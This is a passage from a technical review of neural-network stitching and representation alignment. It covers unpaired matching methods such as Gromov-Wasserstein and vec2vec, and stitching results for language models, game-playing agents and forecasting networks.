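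Godfrey and colleagues also found that reordering and scaling outperformed low-rank linear maps with more adjustable parameters. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds because a low-rank map discards most of the activation. A rank-one map, for instance, passes on only one number per location.

The result depends on the architecture. In a narrow 20-layer ResNet, the restricted maps lost considerably more, especially at later layers. They did worst inside residual blocks, where the theory doesn't predict that they will work. A ResNet's shortcuts add a block's input to its output, so any reordering must be the same at both ends. The losses were also large in vision transformers, which Godfrey and colleagues stitched after each block. Those blocks don't end in an activation function, so nothing there forces two networks to use the same axes.

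### Single units before and after rotation

If ReLU makes a layer's own axes special, single units might correspond to recognisable concepts more often than rotated combinations of units do. Bau and colleagues found this in the image classifier AlexNet in 2017, using network dissection. This method checks whether a unit is active in the parts of images that people have labelled with a concept, such as "dog" or "sky".

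Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on three ImageNet classifiers, rotating the activations by increasing amounts. The number of interpretable units fell as the rotation grew in an ordinary ResNet-50, but not in one they trained without the ReLU at the end of each block. The number rose in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks an activation function at the end of each block.

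This supports the view that the activation function gives the units their special status. But the two networks without a final ReLU had far fewer interpretable units with or without rotation, so rotation had fewer to remove. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* adds evidence by changing the activation function rather than removing it. When new functions singled out different directions, activations clustered around those directions instead of the usual axes.

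### Preferred axes in transformers

A transformer's residual stream is the running sum to which its layers add. No activation function acts directly on it, so *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) lists it as an example of a space without a "privileged basis", meaning that nothing in the architecture favours its coordinate axes. The units inside the MLPs (the small networks within each transformer block) do have a privileged basis, because an activation function acts on each of them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) similarly predicts preferred axes in the MLP and attention branches but not in the residual stream.

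De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) complicate this picture in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They compared the residual streams of 12 language models as they processed 627 sentences. For each unit in one model, they found the most strongly correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the second model's activations, which leaves its similarity table unchanged.

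The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference is small, but the original axes correlated more strongly in every pair of models. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than the original axes. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical", meaning that they are slightly more alike across models than expected by chance but far from a shared set of units.

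De Varda and colleagues also tracked five sizes of the Pythia model through training, comparing copies with different random seeds. The advantage of the original axes rose from about 0.003 before training, which was too small to distinguish from zero, to 0.014 at the end. One possible cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. They did not test this explanation.

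These correlations between models don't show that later layers need these particular axes. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* comes closer to testing this. Mark Oskin inserted a fixed random rotation halfway through a 12-layer language model and trained the whole model with it in place. Seven of eight runs succeeded, averaging 25.7 per cent accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, compared with 26.6 per cent for ordinary models. Across 25 runs, 13 different rotations gave about the same quality. The model could clearly adapt to the rotation, although the rotation was not the only change, since training also included an extra penalty that controlled the direction of the activations.

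A trained network lacked this flexibility. When Oskin applied the rotation to one, its final activations turned 83 degrees away from the direction that the last layer uses to read out the answer.

The normalisation steps also limit which rotations the surrounding weights can absorb. They usually rescale each coordinate separately, so they can accommodate a rotation that only swaps neighbouring coordinates and flips signs, but not one that mixes all coordinates. Oskin tried to undo both kinds of rotation in a trained model with the best coordinate-by-coordinate adjustment. The relative error was 0.05 for the swaps and 0.34 for the rotation that mixed all coordinates.

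A direction can affect a trained model's predictions without being a coordinate axis. Oskin rotated the value vectors in each attention head by 10 degrees towards the *read-out*, the directions from which the last layer predicts the next token. This raised the prediction error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. The ratio fell to about 1 when each token's rotated value was used on its own instead of being averaged with those of other tokens. Oskin concludes that the model mixes tokens in directions away from the read-out, which keeps the predictions for different tokens from blurring together.

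*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also identifies the direction of the currently predicted token as special, and finds that it is nearly perpendicular to the directions in which activations vary most. A similarity score dominated by those high-variance directions could easily miss this direction.

### Changing only the lengths

Frozen layers tolerate changes in the length of activations much better than rotations. Maiorca and colleagues tested changes in length because inverse relative projection loses the length of each activation. They used RoBERTa with a classifier trained on its last layer. In each run, they picked one layer, from the embedding layer (0) to the output layer (12), divided every activation there by its own length and multiplied it by a common factor α. This gives every activation length α, which preserves all cosines but changes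 inner products and distances.

Without rescaling, the classifier was 92 per cent accurate. Rescaling lowered accuracy when α was small, but Maiorca and colleagues (2023) report that the difference became negligible above a certain threshold. On this task, the frozen layers therefore didn't need the differences in length between inputs, provided the common length was not too short. However, accuracy on a single classification task is a lenient measure because it doesn't register changes in confidence, and the experiment rescaled only one layer at a time.

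The earlier two-class example, in which the second class had a bias of 0.5, shows how such a threshold can arise. An activation of length α in the direction (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8α for the first class and 0.6α + 0.5 for the second, so the first class wins only if α is greater than 2.5. The bias matters less as the activation gets longer. Maiorca therefore limits the exact claim to positive factors and a final layer without a bias.

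Inside a transformer, normalisation removes much of the effect of scale. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of an activation's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, so (4, 3) and (8, 6) both become (1, −1). According to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), biases and residual connections spoil this invariance because both can add terms that don't scale with the activation. A model with only attention and normalisation easily learned scale invariance. A full transformer compensated by making its attention outputs longer than the residual activations they were added to.

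Such fixed terms could also explain RoBERTa's losses at small α, since they would outweigh a very short activation. Maiorca and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that normalisation helps and that the information the classifier needs is mostly in the angles.

Networks do not always need normalisation to tolerate rescaling. Maiorca and colleagues also rescaled the inputs to small image classifiers with two hidden layers and no normalisation. With ReLU or the S-shaped tanh, accuracy barely depended on the scale α. With a cosine activation, accuracy rose and fell as α increased, and it matched the original at the inputs' average length. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so in a ReLU network only the biases can make rescaling change the predicted class.

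### Where axes and lengths matter

A frozen network depends on the axes of its activations almost everywhere, because its weights are set for those axes. The table separates this dependence from cases where the architecture itself fixes the axes.

| Point in the network | Axes | Lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Just before a ReLU | Fixed by the architecture, apart from their order | Matter through later biases |
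| Between a ReLU and the next linear layer | The next layer can be corrected for any rotation | Matter through later biases |
| Residual stream | Fixed mainly by the trained weights, with a weak preference learned in training | Matter relative to what later blocks add |
| Queries and keys in attention | Irrelevant if both rotate together just before the comparison | Longer vectors concentrate attention on fewer tokens |
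| Final class scores | Fixed, because each axis stands for one class | Affect confidence, but not which class wins |

A similarity measure that ignores rotations is a reasonable way to describe the residual stream. It can mislead just before a ReLU, because two networks with identical similarity tables can lose different information when the ReLU is applied.

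## Matching two networks without paired inputs

Anchors add information that similarities don't contain, because the experimenter specifies which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. According to Maiorca, correspondence "breaks the symmetry of arbitrary implementation choices". Growing an anchor set from a few known pairs reduces the number of pairs the experimenter must supply, but not to zero.

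Aligning two networks' activations without paired inputs is a stricter test of whether similarity structure alone is enough. The method has to rely on the geometry within each set of activations, so it can succeed only if the networks share a similarity structure that is distinctive enough to identify individual points or clusters.

### Searching for a matching

The basic procedure has four steps.

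1. Compute the distances between all activations within each network.
2. Search for the matching of points that best preserves these distances.
3. Treat the matched points as anchors and fit a map to them, usually a rotation.
4. Pass the front network's activations through the map to the end network's frozen later layers.

Let d be the distances in the front network and d′ those in the end network. A matching π assigns each front point i to an end point π(i). Its cost adds up the squared changes in distance over all pairs of points:

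cost(π) = Σ (d(i, j) − d′(π(i), π(j)))².

In the running example, the distances are 4.24 between x and a, 4.47 between x and b, and 1.41 between a and b. If the front network's cloud is a rotated copy of the end network's, the squared differences between matched distances sum to 0 for the correct matching. The sum is between 16 and 19 for four of the five wrong matchings, but only 0.11 for the one that swaps a and b. Errors of little more than 0.1 in the distances could give that matching the smallest sum. The best orthogonal map for it leaves x almost in place but sends a from (1, 0) to about (0.26, 0.97). The end network's rule, which checks whether the first coordinate is larger than the second, would then give the wrong answer for a.

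Three points have only six matchings, but the number grows so fast that checking them all soon becomes impractical. The choices also depend on one another, because whether a point belongs with "cat" depends on which point we matched with "dog". Mathematicians call this a *quadratic assignment problem*, and no known method solves every large case quickly.

*Optimal transport* makes the search easier by allowing fractional matches. Each point has a fixed amount of weight, which the method can split among several points in the other network and adjust in small steps. Ordinary optimal transport needs a measure of how far each point is from each possible match, but distances between points in different networks are meaningless when the networks use unrelated axes. The *Gromov-Wasserstein* version instead compares distances within one network to distances within the other, as in the formula above.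 It can still stop at a matching that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

### When several matchings fit equally well

Even a perfect search can't identify the correct matching if the similarity structure is symmetric. Suppose two networks each represent cats, dogs and trucks as three round, equally large clusters, and every pair of clusters is the same distance apart. All six ways of matching the clusters preserve every distance. One gets all three classes right, three get one right, and two get none right. If we pick a matching at random, the expected accuracy is one third, the same as guessing the label. More photographs wouldn't help, because they would only fill in the same three clusters.

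Uneven distances remove the ambiguity, as the table shows.

| Cat–dog | Cat–truck | Dog–truck | Matchings that fit perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | All six |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | The correct one, and the one that swaps cats and dogs |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | The correct one only |

With ten equally spaced clusters, every matching fits, so we would need to know nine of the pairs to determine the tenth. The same symmetry lets a stitching map shift every label at a classifier's last layer.

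Two networks can therefore have identical similarity structures that no unpaired method can match, so a failed match is weak evidence that the structures differ. Other differences between clusters, such as an elongated shape or a larger number of points, can distinguish them. Individual photographs within a cluster may still be impossible to tell apart.

### Matching images with words

In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match image classes with their names. For each class, they averaged an image encoder's activations over all its photographs and a language model's activations over several short texts naming it. They then searched for the matching with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein cost.

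The table compares search methods for one pair of models on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with results averaged over 20 runs. FAQ is another method that improves a matching step by step.

| Search method | Cost | Correct matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 1.81 | 6.5 |
| Optimal transport | 1.31 | 33.5 |
| FAQ | 0.55 | 38.0 |
| Schnaus and colleagues' solver | 0.32 | 100 |

The optimal matching was correct every time, but FAQ, an approximate search, mismatched 62 per cent of the classes, even though its objective value was much closer to the optimum than to that of a random matching. When an approximate search fails, the cause may therefore be the search rather than the geometry.

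Other pairs of models did less well. With a different language model, the best image encoder reached 80 per cent on CIFAR-10, and most encoders beat the 10 per cent expected by chance. Schnaus and colleagues also matched larger sets of classes, often accurately when there were fewer than about 40. But they used the correct pairing to select classes whose similarities agreed well, so an arbitrary set of that size would probably be harder to match.

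The main test also used labels to group the photographs before averaging them. When Schnaus and colleagues replaced these groups with clusters found automatically, their best model named 51 per cent of the photographs correctly. More recent methods may do better. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) cites work that uses shared geometry to align different types of data without any pairs.

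### A handful of anchors

In *Latent Functional Maps*, Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) match patterns across the whole cloud of activations instead of matching individual points directly. They first build a graph for each network by linking every activation to its nearest neighbours, typically 300. A pattern assigns a number to each point on the graph, and they compute the 50 smoothest patterns, those whose numbers change least between neighbours. A *latent functional map* is a 50-by-50 matrix that converts patterns on one graph into patterns on the other.

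To find this matrix, the method needs some patterns that correspond across the networks. With a pair of anchors, the distance from every point to the anchor gives one such pattern. Without anchors, the method can use the *heat kernel signature*, which describes how quickly heat placed at a point would spread through the graph. Points in symmetric positions have the same signature, so the signature can't resolve the ambiguity in the three-cluster example. Fumero and colleagues then use the matrix to match individual points and fit an ordinary rotation to the matches.

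They tested the method on FastText and Word2Vec word vectors. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the correct word.

| Method | 2 anchors | 5 anchors | 50 anchors | 300 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative representations | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Rotation fitted to the anchors | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Latent functional map, then rotation | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Five known pairs were enough to match the two sets, but using only two was useless. The rest of the information came from the geometry of the 2,000 words in each graph. Both graphs used the same words, so every point had an exact counterpart. The remaining 18,000 words were used for testing.

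Photographs of 200 bird species were much harder. With 5 anchors the score was 0.05. With 50 it was 0.24, compared with 0.06 for a rotation fitted to the same anchors. With 250, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.34 and 0.33.

Fumero and colleagues also stitched image encoders to classifiers without any anchors and often got high accuracy. But they gave the method labels marking which points belonged to each class in each network. These labels identify matching clusters across the networks, information that a symmetric structure lacks. The experiment therefore shows that stitching can work without paired photographs, but it does not show that stitching can work from geometry alone. Fumero and colleagues say that performance without any supervision still needs improvement.

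### Searching for a rotation directly

*Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* skips the matching of points and searches for the rotation or reflection that makes one cloud overlap the other. After scaling all activations to length 1, the method gives each candidate map R the score

J(R) = average of exp(−θ²/2σ²),

where θ is the angle between a rotated point from one network and a point from the other. The average covers every such combination of points, so the method doesn't need to know which points correspond. The score is high when dense regions land on dense regions.

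The width σ determines how close two points must be to count. The search starts with a random map and a σ of about 4 radians, so even opposite directions count 73 per cent as much as identical ones. It then improves the map in small steps while lowering σ to about 0.1, where points 17 degrees apart count for only about 1 per cent. This aligns the overall shapes before the details. Many runs still end with a wrong alignment, because several rotations may fit equally well while σ is large. The researchers therefore used 50 random starts and kept the map with the highest score.

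They tested the method on pairs of image classifiers of the same design, using 1,024 activations from each network. The table gives the stitched models' accuracy in per cent.

| Data set | Rotation fitted to 1,024 pairs | Rotation found without pairs | Latent functional map without pairs | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.79 | 96.55 | 27.73 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.48 | 72.80 | 19.62 | 10 |
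| CIFAR-100 | 34.51 | 31.20 | 1.42 | 1 |

In these networks, geometry supplied nearly all the information that the pairs provide. The clusters can't have been perfectly symmetric, since accuracy would then have been near chance on average. However, a rotation may not be a good enough map for every task. On CIFAR-100, even the rotation fitted to all the pairs gave only 34.51 per cent accuracy.

The test was also easier than one that gave each network a separate set of photographs. The paired fit used all 1,024 points, so both networks had apparently processed the same images, and the experimenters had only withheld the pairing.

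The researchers say the method is highly unstable and that small changes in its settings sometimes have large, unexplained effects. In a layer-by-layer test on CIFAR-10, they report results for the settings that gave the best stitching accuracy. With those settings, the unpaired rotation came within 2 points of the paired one at four of five layers and was 9 points worse at the other. Choosing settings by accuracy requires labels, so this test isn't fully unsupervised. The main experiment uses the geometric score to choose among its 50 starts, so that choice doesn't require labels.

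For more complex spaces, such as word vectors and the embeddings of the image-text model CLIP, the method often still needs anchors. With 100 English-French word pairs as anchors, it found some translations outside that list. It ranked the correct French word first for "forest", second for "horse", third for "flower" and seventh for "bird". The latent functional map ranked the correct word in the top ten only for "forest", in fourth place.

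*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) fits rotations between different people's brain responses to images, without using paired inputs. The correct image ranked first in 78 per cent of searches, averaged over 56 ordered pairs of people. This rose to 82 per cent when the researchers made the rotations consistent, so that mapping one person's responses to another's gives the same result whether done directly or through a third person's.

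### Text embeddings from different texts

The strongest results without pairs come from text embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector for search. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. For each pair of models, they drew two sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. The sets shared no passages, so no vector had an exact counterpart.

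The method trains small networks that convert each model's vectors into a common space and from there into the other model's space. Training combines several goals:

- Separate networks try to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool them.
- Translating a vector to the other model and back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve the inner products between passages.

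In a test on one pair of models, dropping either of the last two goals reduced accuracy to zero.

Jha and colleagues measured accuracy by translating a passage's vector and checking whether the nearest vector in the other space belonged to the same passage. Three of their five text-only models were built on BERT, and vectors from these three were compatible without translation, so the table covers only pairs of models built on different pretrained networks. The averages are computed from the published results for each pair, with 14 ordered pairs in each of the first three rows and 10 for CLIP.

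| Test | Candidates | Average accuracy (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New passages from the training collection | 8,192 | 95 | 82–100 |
| Tweets | 800 | 92 | 53–100 |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 21 | 1–60 |
| New passages, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 24 | 0–72 |

Standard optimal transport methods scored close to zero on the new passages, even though Jha and colleagues gave them both models' vectors for the same passages.

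The average cosine between translated and correct vectors fell only from about 0.81 on Wikipedia passages to 0.76 on medical records, so the poor medical result doesn't mean that the translation broke down. Medical records probably resemble one another more than Wikipedia passages do, so an error of similar size more often leaves the translated vector closest to the wrong record. For the same reason, high matching accuracy on varied passages doesn't mean that the translation is precise.

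Training was also unreliable. For two models built on different networks, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80 per cent accuracy within a fixed training time, compared with 14 of 15 for two related models. The method also needed a lot of data. When Jha and colleagues gave it a million vectors from one model but only 10,000 from the other, accuracy was 1 per cent, rising to 81 per cent with 50,000.

Because vec2vec uses nonlinear maps, its success doesn't establish that the models share angles. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, repeated the main experiment with a nearly orthogonal map, following the procedure at the start of this section more closely:

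1. Centre each cloud, scale the vectors to length 1, and group them into 20 clusters.
2. Match the cluster centres by comparing their tables of cosines, and use them as anchors for relative representations.
3. Repeat with 30 different clusterings and join the resulting lists, so that the errors of a few bad matchings matter less.
4. Pair each vector with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours from the other model, as measured by these lists, and fit a rotation.
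5. Translate the vectors, find their neighbours again, refit the rotation, and repeat.

With about 26,000 passages per model and again no overlap, accuracy was between 96 and 100 per cent for all 20 ordered pairs of models. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. The method was also much more stable. One pair of models needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and its occasional failed runs still reached about 90 per cent accuracy.

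According to Dar, this works where optimal transport failed because 20 cluster centres are far easier to match than thousands of passages. Clusters can also correspond when no two passages do. This fits Schnaus and colleagues' finding that only a very good solution to the matching problem is useful.

The result is good evidence that these models have similar angles between their vectors after centring, and that the shared structure has no symmetry strong enough to make the search settle on a wrong match. The agreement is still far from exact, with an average cosine between a translated vector and the correct one of between 0.49 and 0.71. That is enough to single out one passage among 8,192 but might not be for a sensitive decoder. Part of the gap comes from the centring, which removes a large component that all the vectors share.

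Jha and colleagues passed translated vectors to a program that reconstructs text from an embedding, then used a language model to judge whether the output revealed anything about the original email. For some pairs of models, the output did so for as many as 80 per cent of 50 emails. The standard is lenient, since one correct company name or date may be enough, but the result means that someone who steals a database of embeddings could learn about the texts without access to the model that produced them.

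In both studies, the two sets of training passages came from the same collection, so they covered similar topics in similar proportions. This helps much less than a list of pairs would, but it is still information from outside the similarity tables. If one set had been about medicine and the other about sport, the clusters in one would have had no true counterparts in the other.

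## Results on language models, control policies and forecasting models

Most of the successful joins so far pass an activation to a linear classifier or a small decoder, which runs once per input. A mismatch at the join can cause larger errors if many frozen layers follow it, or if the network's output affects its next input, as when a language model writes text or an agent plays a game.

### Joining language models in the middle

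Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined pairs of language models from the same family but of different sizes. They fitted an affine map in each direction between the two residual streams by direct matching, and added a penalty that pushed the maps to undo each other. They paired a chosen layer of the smaller model with the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated best with its own.

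The table gives the cross-entropy loss for predicting the next token of web text.

| Front → end | Frozen layers after the join | Front alone | End alone | Stitched | Increase over end alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 8 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 27% |
| GPT-2 Small → Medium | 14 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 11% |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 9 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 39% |
| Pythia 160M → 70M | 3 | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 | 17% |
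| GPT-2 Medium → Small | 6 | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B → 2B | 6 | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 8% |

The percentage increases in loss understate how much predictions worsen, because the loss is a logarithm. Joining GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium raises the loss by 0.31, so the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 27 per cent. For Gemma 2B to 9B, it falls by about 60 per cent.

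Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals and limited by the smaller model of each pair. That fits GPT-2 Small to Medium, where the stitched model performs almost as well as GPT-2 Small. But all six stitched models perform worse than both of their original models, so stitching itself reduces performance.

Depth doesn't explain the differences. Of the three joins from a smaller to a larger model, the one with the most layers after it did best. The comparison is loose, though, because the families had different training data, and the test text imitates the collection used to train GPT-2. Task-loss matching might also reduce the losses, but the researchers avoided it because it takes more computation.

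Mapping the smaller model's activations into the larger model's space and back raised the loss by less than 1 per cent. This is weak evidence about whether the models share features, because training directly penalised the two maps for failing to undo each other.

Retraining can remove the mismatch that a linear map leaves. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) joins the early layers of a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, to the later layers of a model that scores finished images. The stitched model can then score an image while it is still noisy. The method uses an exact linear fit only to choose where to join the two models. It then trains both the map and the later layers, which takes about ten hours on one graphics processor for a typical pair. The result is a useful tool, but because training changes the later layers, it doesn't test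 whether the original ones work with the converted activations.

### Carrying over single directions

Researchers often look for a language model's features, which are directions in its activations that stand for something recognisable. One method is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Chen and colleagues used their maps to convert a small model's autoencoder for use in the larger model.

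Without further training, the converted autoencoders worked poorly, leaving as much as 42 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained in the Gemma pair. One reason is that activations have 2,304 dimensions in the smaller Gemma model and 3,584 in the larger one, so the converted features can't reach every direction in the larger space. But using a converted autoencoder as the starting point for further training reduced the computation needed for a good result in the larger Pythia model by 30 to 50 per cent.

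To find out which features transfer, the researchers had another language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. They called a feature *structural* if it was active in every version of a sentence, and *semantic* otherwise. A feature that responds to the last comma in a list, for example, is structural. They then compared each feature's contribution to next-token predictions before and after transfer from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The sorting is rough, because the rewriting model sometimes changed more or less than it should have.

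Probes, which are small classifiers that detect some property of the text from the activations, transferred well from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one. Averaged over eight two-class data sets, they were about as accurate on the larger model's converted activations as probes trained on the larger model itself.

Results for steering vectors were more mixed. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, usually the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text. Chen and colleagues took vectors that make a model answer in another language and moved them between the two Gemma models. The vectors worked on average, but for individual languages the transfer was often either nearly complete or nearly absent, and it tended to be better for more common languages. Vectors that make a model follow formatting instructions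 transferred less well.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map relates the activations of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They moved steering vectors from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B and tested them on multiple-choice questions. At each steering strength, they compared the larger model's preferences under the transferred vector with its preferences under a vector computed in the larger model itself. The two sets of preferences were highly correlated on most tasks.

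This correlation can overstate how well a steering vector transfers. At a steering strength of zero, both sets of preferences come from the same unsteered model and match perfectly, so at low strengths even a transferred vector that did nothing would produce a high correlation. Comparing the *changes* in preference would be a stricter test. Bello and colleagues note that a concurrent study found mixed or negative results for affine maps.

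If the map is Ax + c, the constant shift c cancels when one converted activation is subtracted from another, (Ax + c) − (Ay + c) = A(x − y), so a steering vector needs only A. Chen and colleagues leave the shift out, but the formula given by Bello and colleagues adds it, which pushes the model in a fixed direction unrelated to the intended behaviour.

Both earlier studies stay within model families. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) covers 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Its map builds each layer of the end network from a weighted mixture of the front network's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt, and then applies a small nonlinear network. Mixing several layers worked better than pairing each layer with a single counterpart. Its advantage over pairing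 layers by relative depth was largest when the two models came from different families.

The genuine activation closest to a converted one came from the same prompt in 81 to 85 per cent of cases, so retrieval works on varied prompts as well as on the template sentences of the earlier test. Next-token predictions matched less well, with roughly three of the five most likely tokens in common. Pairs that included Gemma did consistently worse.

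Sudakov and colleagues also transferred probes that detect when a model is about to answer a trivia question wrongly. The average AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5, and the best alternative method scored between 0.65 and 0.66. These scores are low for a detector, but the map may not be the cause. Two models get different questions wrong, so a probe trained on one model's mistakes may not suit the other even if the map is perfect.

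Transferring a steering vector between models is easier than stitching two models together. In a stitched model, the later layers receive only the map's output. With a transferred steering vector, they receive the model's own activations plus one added direction. If that direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the correct one, scaling it up can compensate, provided the orthogonal component does no harm. Successful steering is therefore weaker evidence of compatibility than a low next-token loss in a stitched model.

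### Writing text

Next-token loss doesn't measure whether errors build up, because each prediction starts from the correct preceding tokens. When a model generates text, it predicts each token from the ones it has already generated, so a poor token affects everything that follows.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) stitches together language models of 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An affine map converts one model's activations just before its last layer into input for another model's prediction head, the layer that scores possible next tokens. The combined model generates up to 128 tokens. Pairs whose output closely resembled that of the original models generated coherent text, while pairs with low resemblance generated nonsense. The nonsense could come from errors building up over the text or from a map that was poor from the first token, but not from errors growing through many layers,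 because only one layer follows the join.

*KLAS* (2026) joins models at a deeper point, connecting early blocks of Llama 3.2 1B to later blocks of Llama 3.2 3B. It chooses where to join them by comparing the next-token predictions that linear probes can read from each layer. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, this method scored slightly higher for word overlap with reference answers than choosing by layer count, with 0.593 against 0.576 for the smaller stitched models and 0.645 against 0.631 for the larger ones. The location of the join therefore matters a little, but without scores for the whole Llama models we can't tell how much stitching lowered the scores.

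### Driving, landing and playing

In an agent that plays a video game from images, an encoder processes the screen and a *controller* chooses the next action, which changes the next screen. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, trained agents with relative representations so that one agent's controller could work with another agent's encoder. Each controller consists of a few ordinary layers.

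The researchers obtained parallel anchors by replaying the same actions in two versions of a game, or by recolouring the images. The encoder keeps changing while the agent learns, so the anchors' activations drift and the meaning of every similarity shifts. To slow this drift, they used a moving average of the anchors' activations.

In a follow-up, *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary agents and joined them with a fitted affine or orthogonal map. Both studies used CarRacing, a game of driving a car around a track seen from above. The table shows averages of the published scores. "Whole" agents use their own encoder. Except in the second row, the stitched scores are averages over encoders trained on green, red and blue grass.

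| Task | Whole, absolute | Whole, relative | Stitched, no map | Stitched, relative | Stitched, fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driving | 845 | 813 | 93 | 792 | 819 |
| Standard driving, distant camera | 872 | 820 | 73 | 575 | 718 |
| Scrambled controls | 879 | 874 | 127 | 792 | 839 |
| Slow driving | 996 | 624 | 109 | 436 | 778 |

With different grass colours, stitched agents drove almost as well as unstitched ones, even though an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The distant camera was harder, probably because it changes the size of everything in the image.

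In slow driving, training with relative representations lowered the score from 996 to 624 (the re-encoding loss), and swapping the encoder lowered it further to 436 (the swapping loss). The fitted map avoids the re-encoding loss because its controllers learned from absolute coordinates. Slow-driving scores also varied widely between stitched agents. This version of the task deducts 100 points when the car goes too fast, so a small misjudgement can lower the score a lot.

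Joined agents did much worse than whole agents in LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft gently. Whole agents scored 192 to 221 under normal gravity. Agents joined with a fitted map scored between 8 and 52, compared with about −400 without a map. The score was only 19 even when the two agents differed only in their random seed. With controllers trained in weaker gravity, the fitted map raised the scores only from −271 and −276 to −204 and −242.

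The collapse is surprising because the converted activations looked accurate. In both games, the cosine similarity between matching frames averaged between 0.92 and 0.99. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that a slight misalignment is enough to send the spacecraft off course. The cosine similarity may also overstate how good the map is, since frames from the same game look much alike even when they don't match.

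Ricciardi and colleagues had found a similar drop with relative representations in three Atari games.

| Game | Whole, relative | Stitched, no map | Stitched, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (−21 to 21) | 21 | −21 | 1 |
| Boxing (−100 to 100) | 92 | −27 | 47 |
| Breakout | 114 | 10 | 33 |

They argue that these games demand precision, whereas a car that drifts can steer back. The Pong results suggest, more specifically, that some stitched agents win almost every point and others lose almost every point. The average score was 1, but the standard deviation was between 17 and 20 in every combination, on a scale from −21 to 21. An average near 0 with such a spread is possible only if most scores lie near one end or the other.

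### Forecasting

In *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters*, Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict seven simulated systems, such as a double pendulum. Each network reads a stretch of past values and forecasts the next 50 steps, in most designs all at once. The researchers used 32 anchors to stitch encoders and decoders for the Lorenz system, three linked equations whose solutions are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point soon grow large.

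The table gives the mean squared error for simple feed-forward networks and transformers. Each variable has a variance of about 1, so always forecasting its average would give an error of about 1.

| Encoder → decoder | Absolute coordinates | Relative representations |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward → feed-forward | 1.66 | 0.38 |
| Transformer → transformer | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Transformer → feed-forward | 1.54 | 2.02 |
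| Feed-forward → transformer | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Feed-forward → feed-forward with repeated step | 2.46 | 2.82 |
| Transformer → feed-forward with repeated step | 2.12 | 9.52 |

Relative representations helped within each family, except in one combination with the "repeated step" design. Stitching transformers to feed-forward decoders produced forecasts worse than always predicting the average, with either kind of input. With the 32 cosines used here, the two families don't share enough structure for this task.

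Transformer decoders did fairly well with absolute coordinates from any encoder, and Kucukahmetler and colleagues call them strong universal decoders. This is odd, since the encoders were trained separately. A decoder that works with every encoder may be making little use of the encoder's output. Feeding the decoder random activations would test this.

Swapping barely changed the error of the feed-forward networks, which is 0.38 with or without stitching. An unstitched transformer has an error of only 0.005, and stitching adds about 0.04, making the error nearly nine times as large. The same increase would raise the feed-forward error by only a tenth. A model that is already inaccurate can therefore appear easier to stitch.

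The study also compared each encoder's relative representations with those computed directly from the observed data.

| Network | Forecast error | Cosine with the data's relative representations |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.005 | 0.73 |
| Recurrent network | 0.010 | 0.91 |
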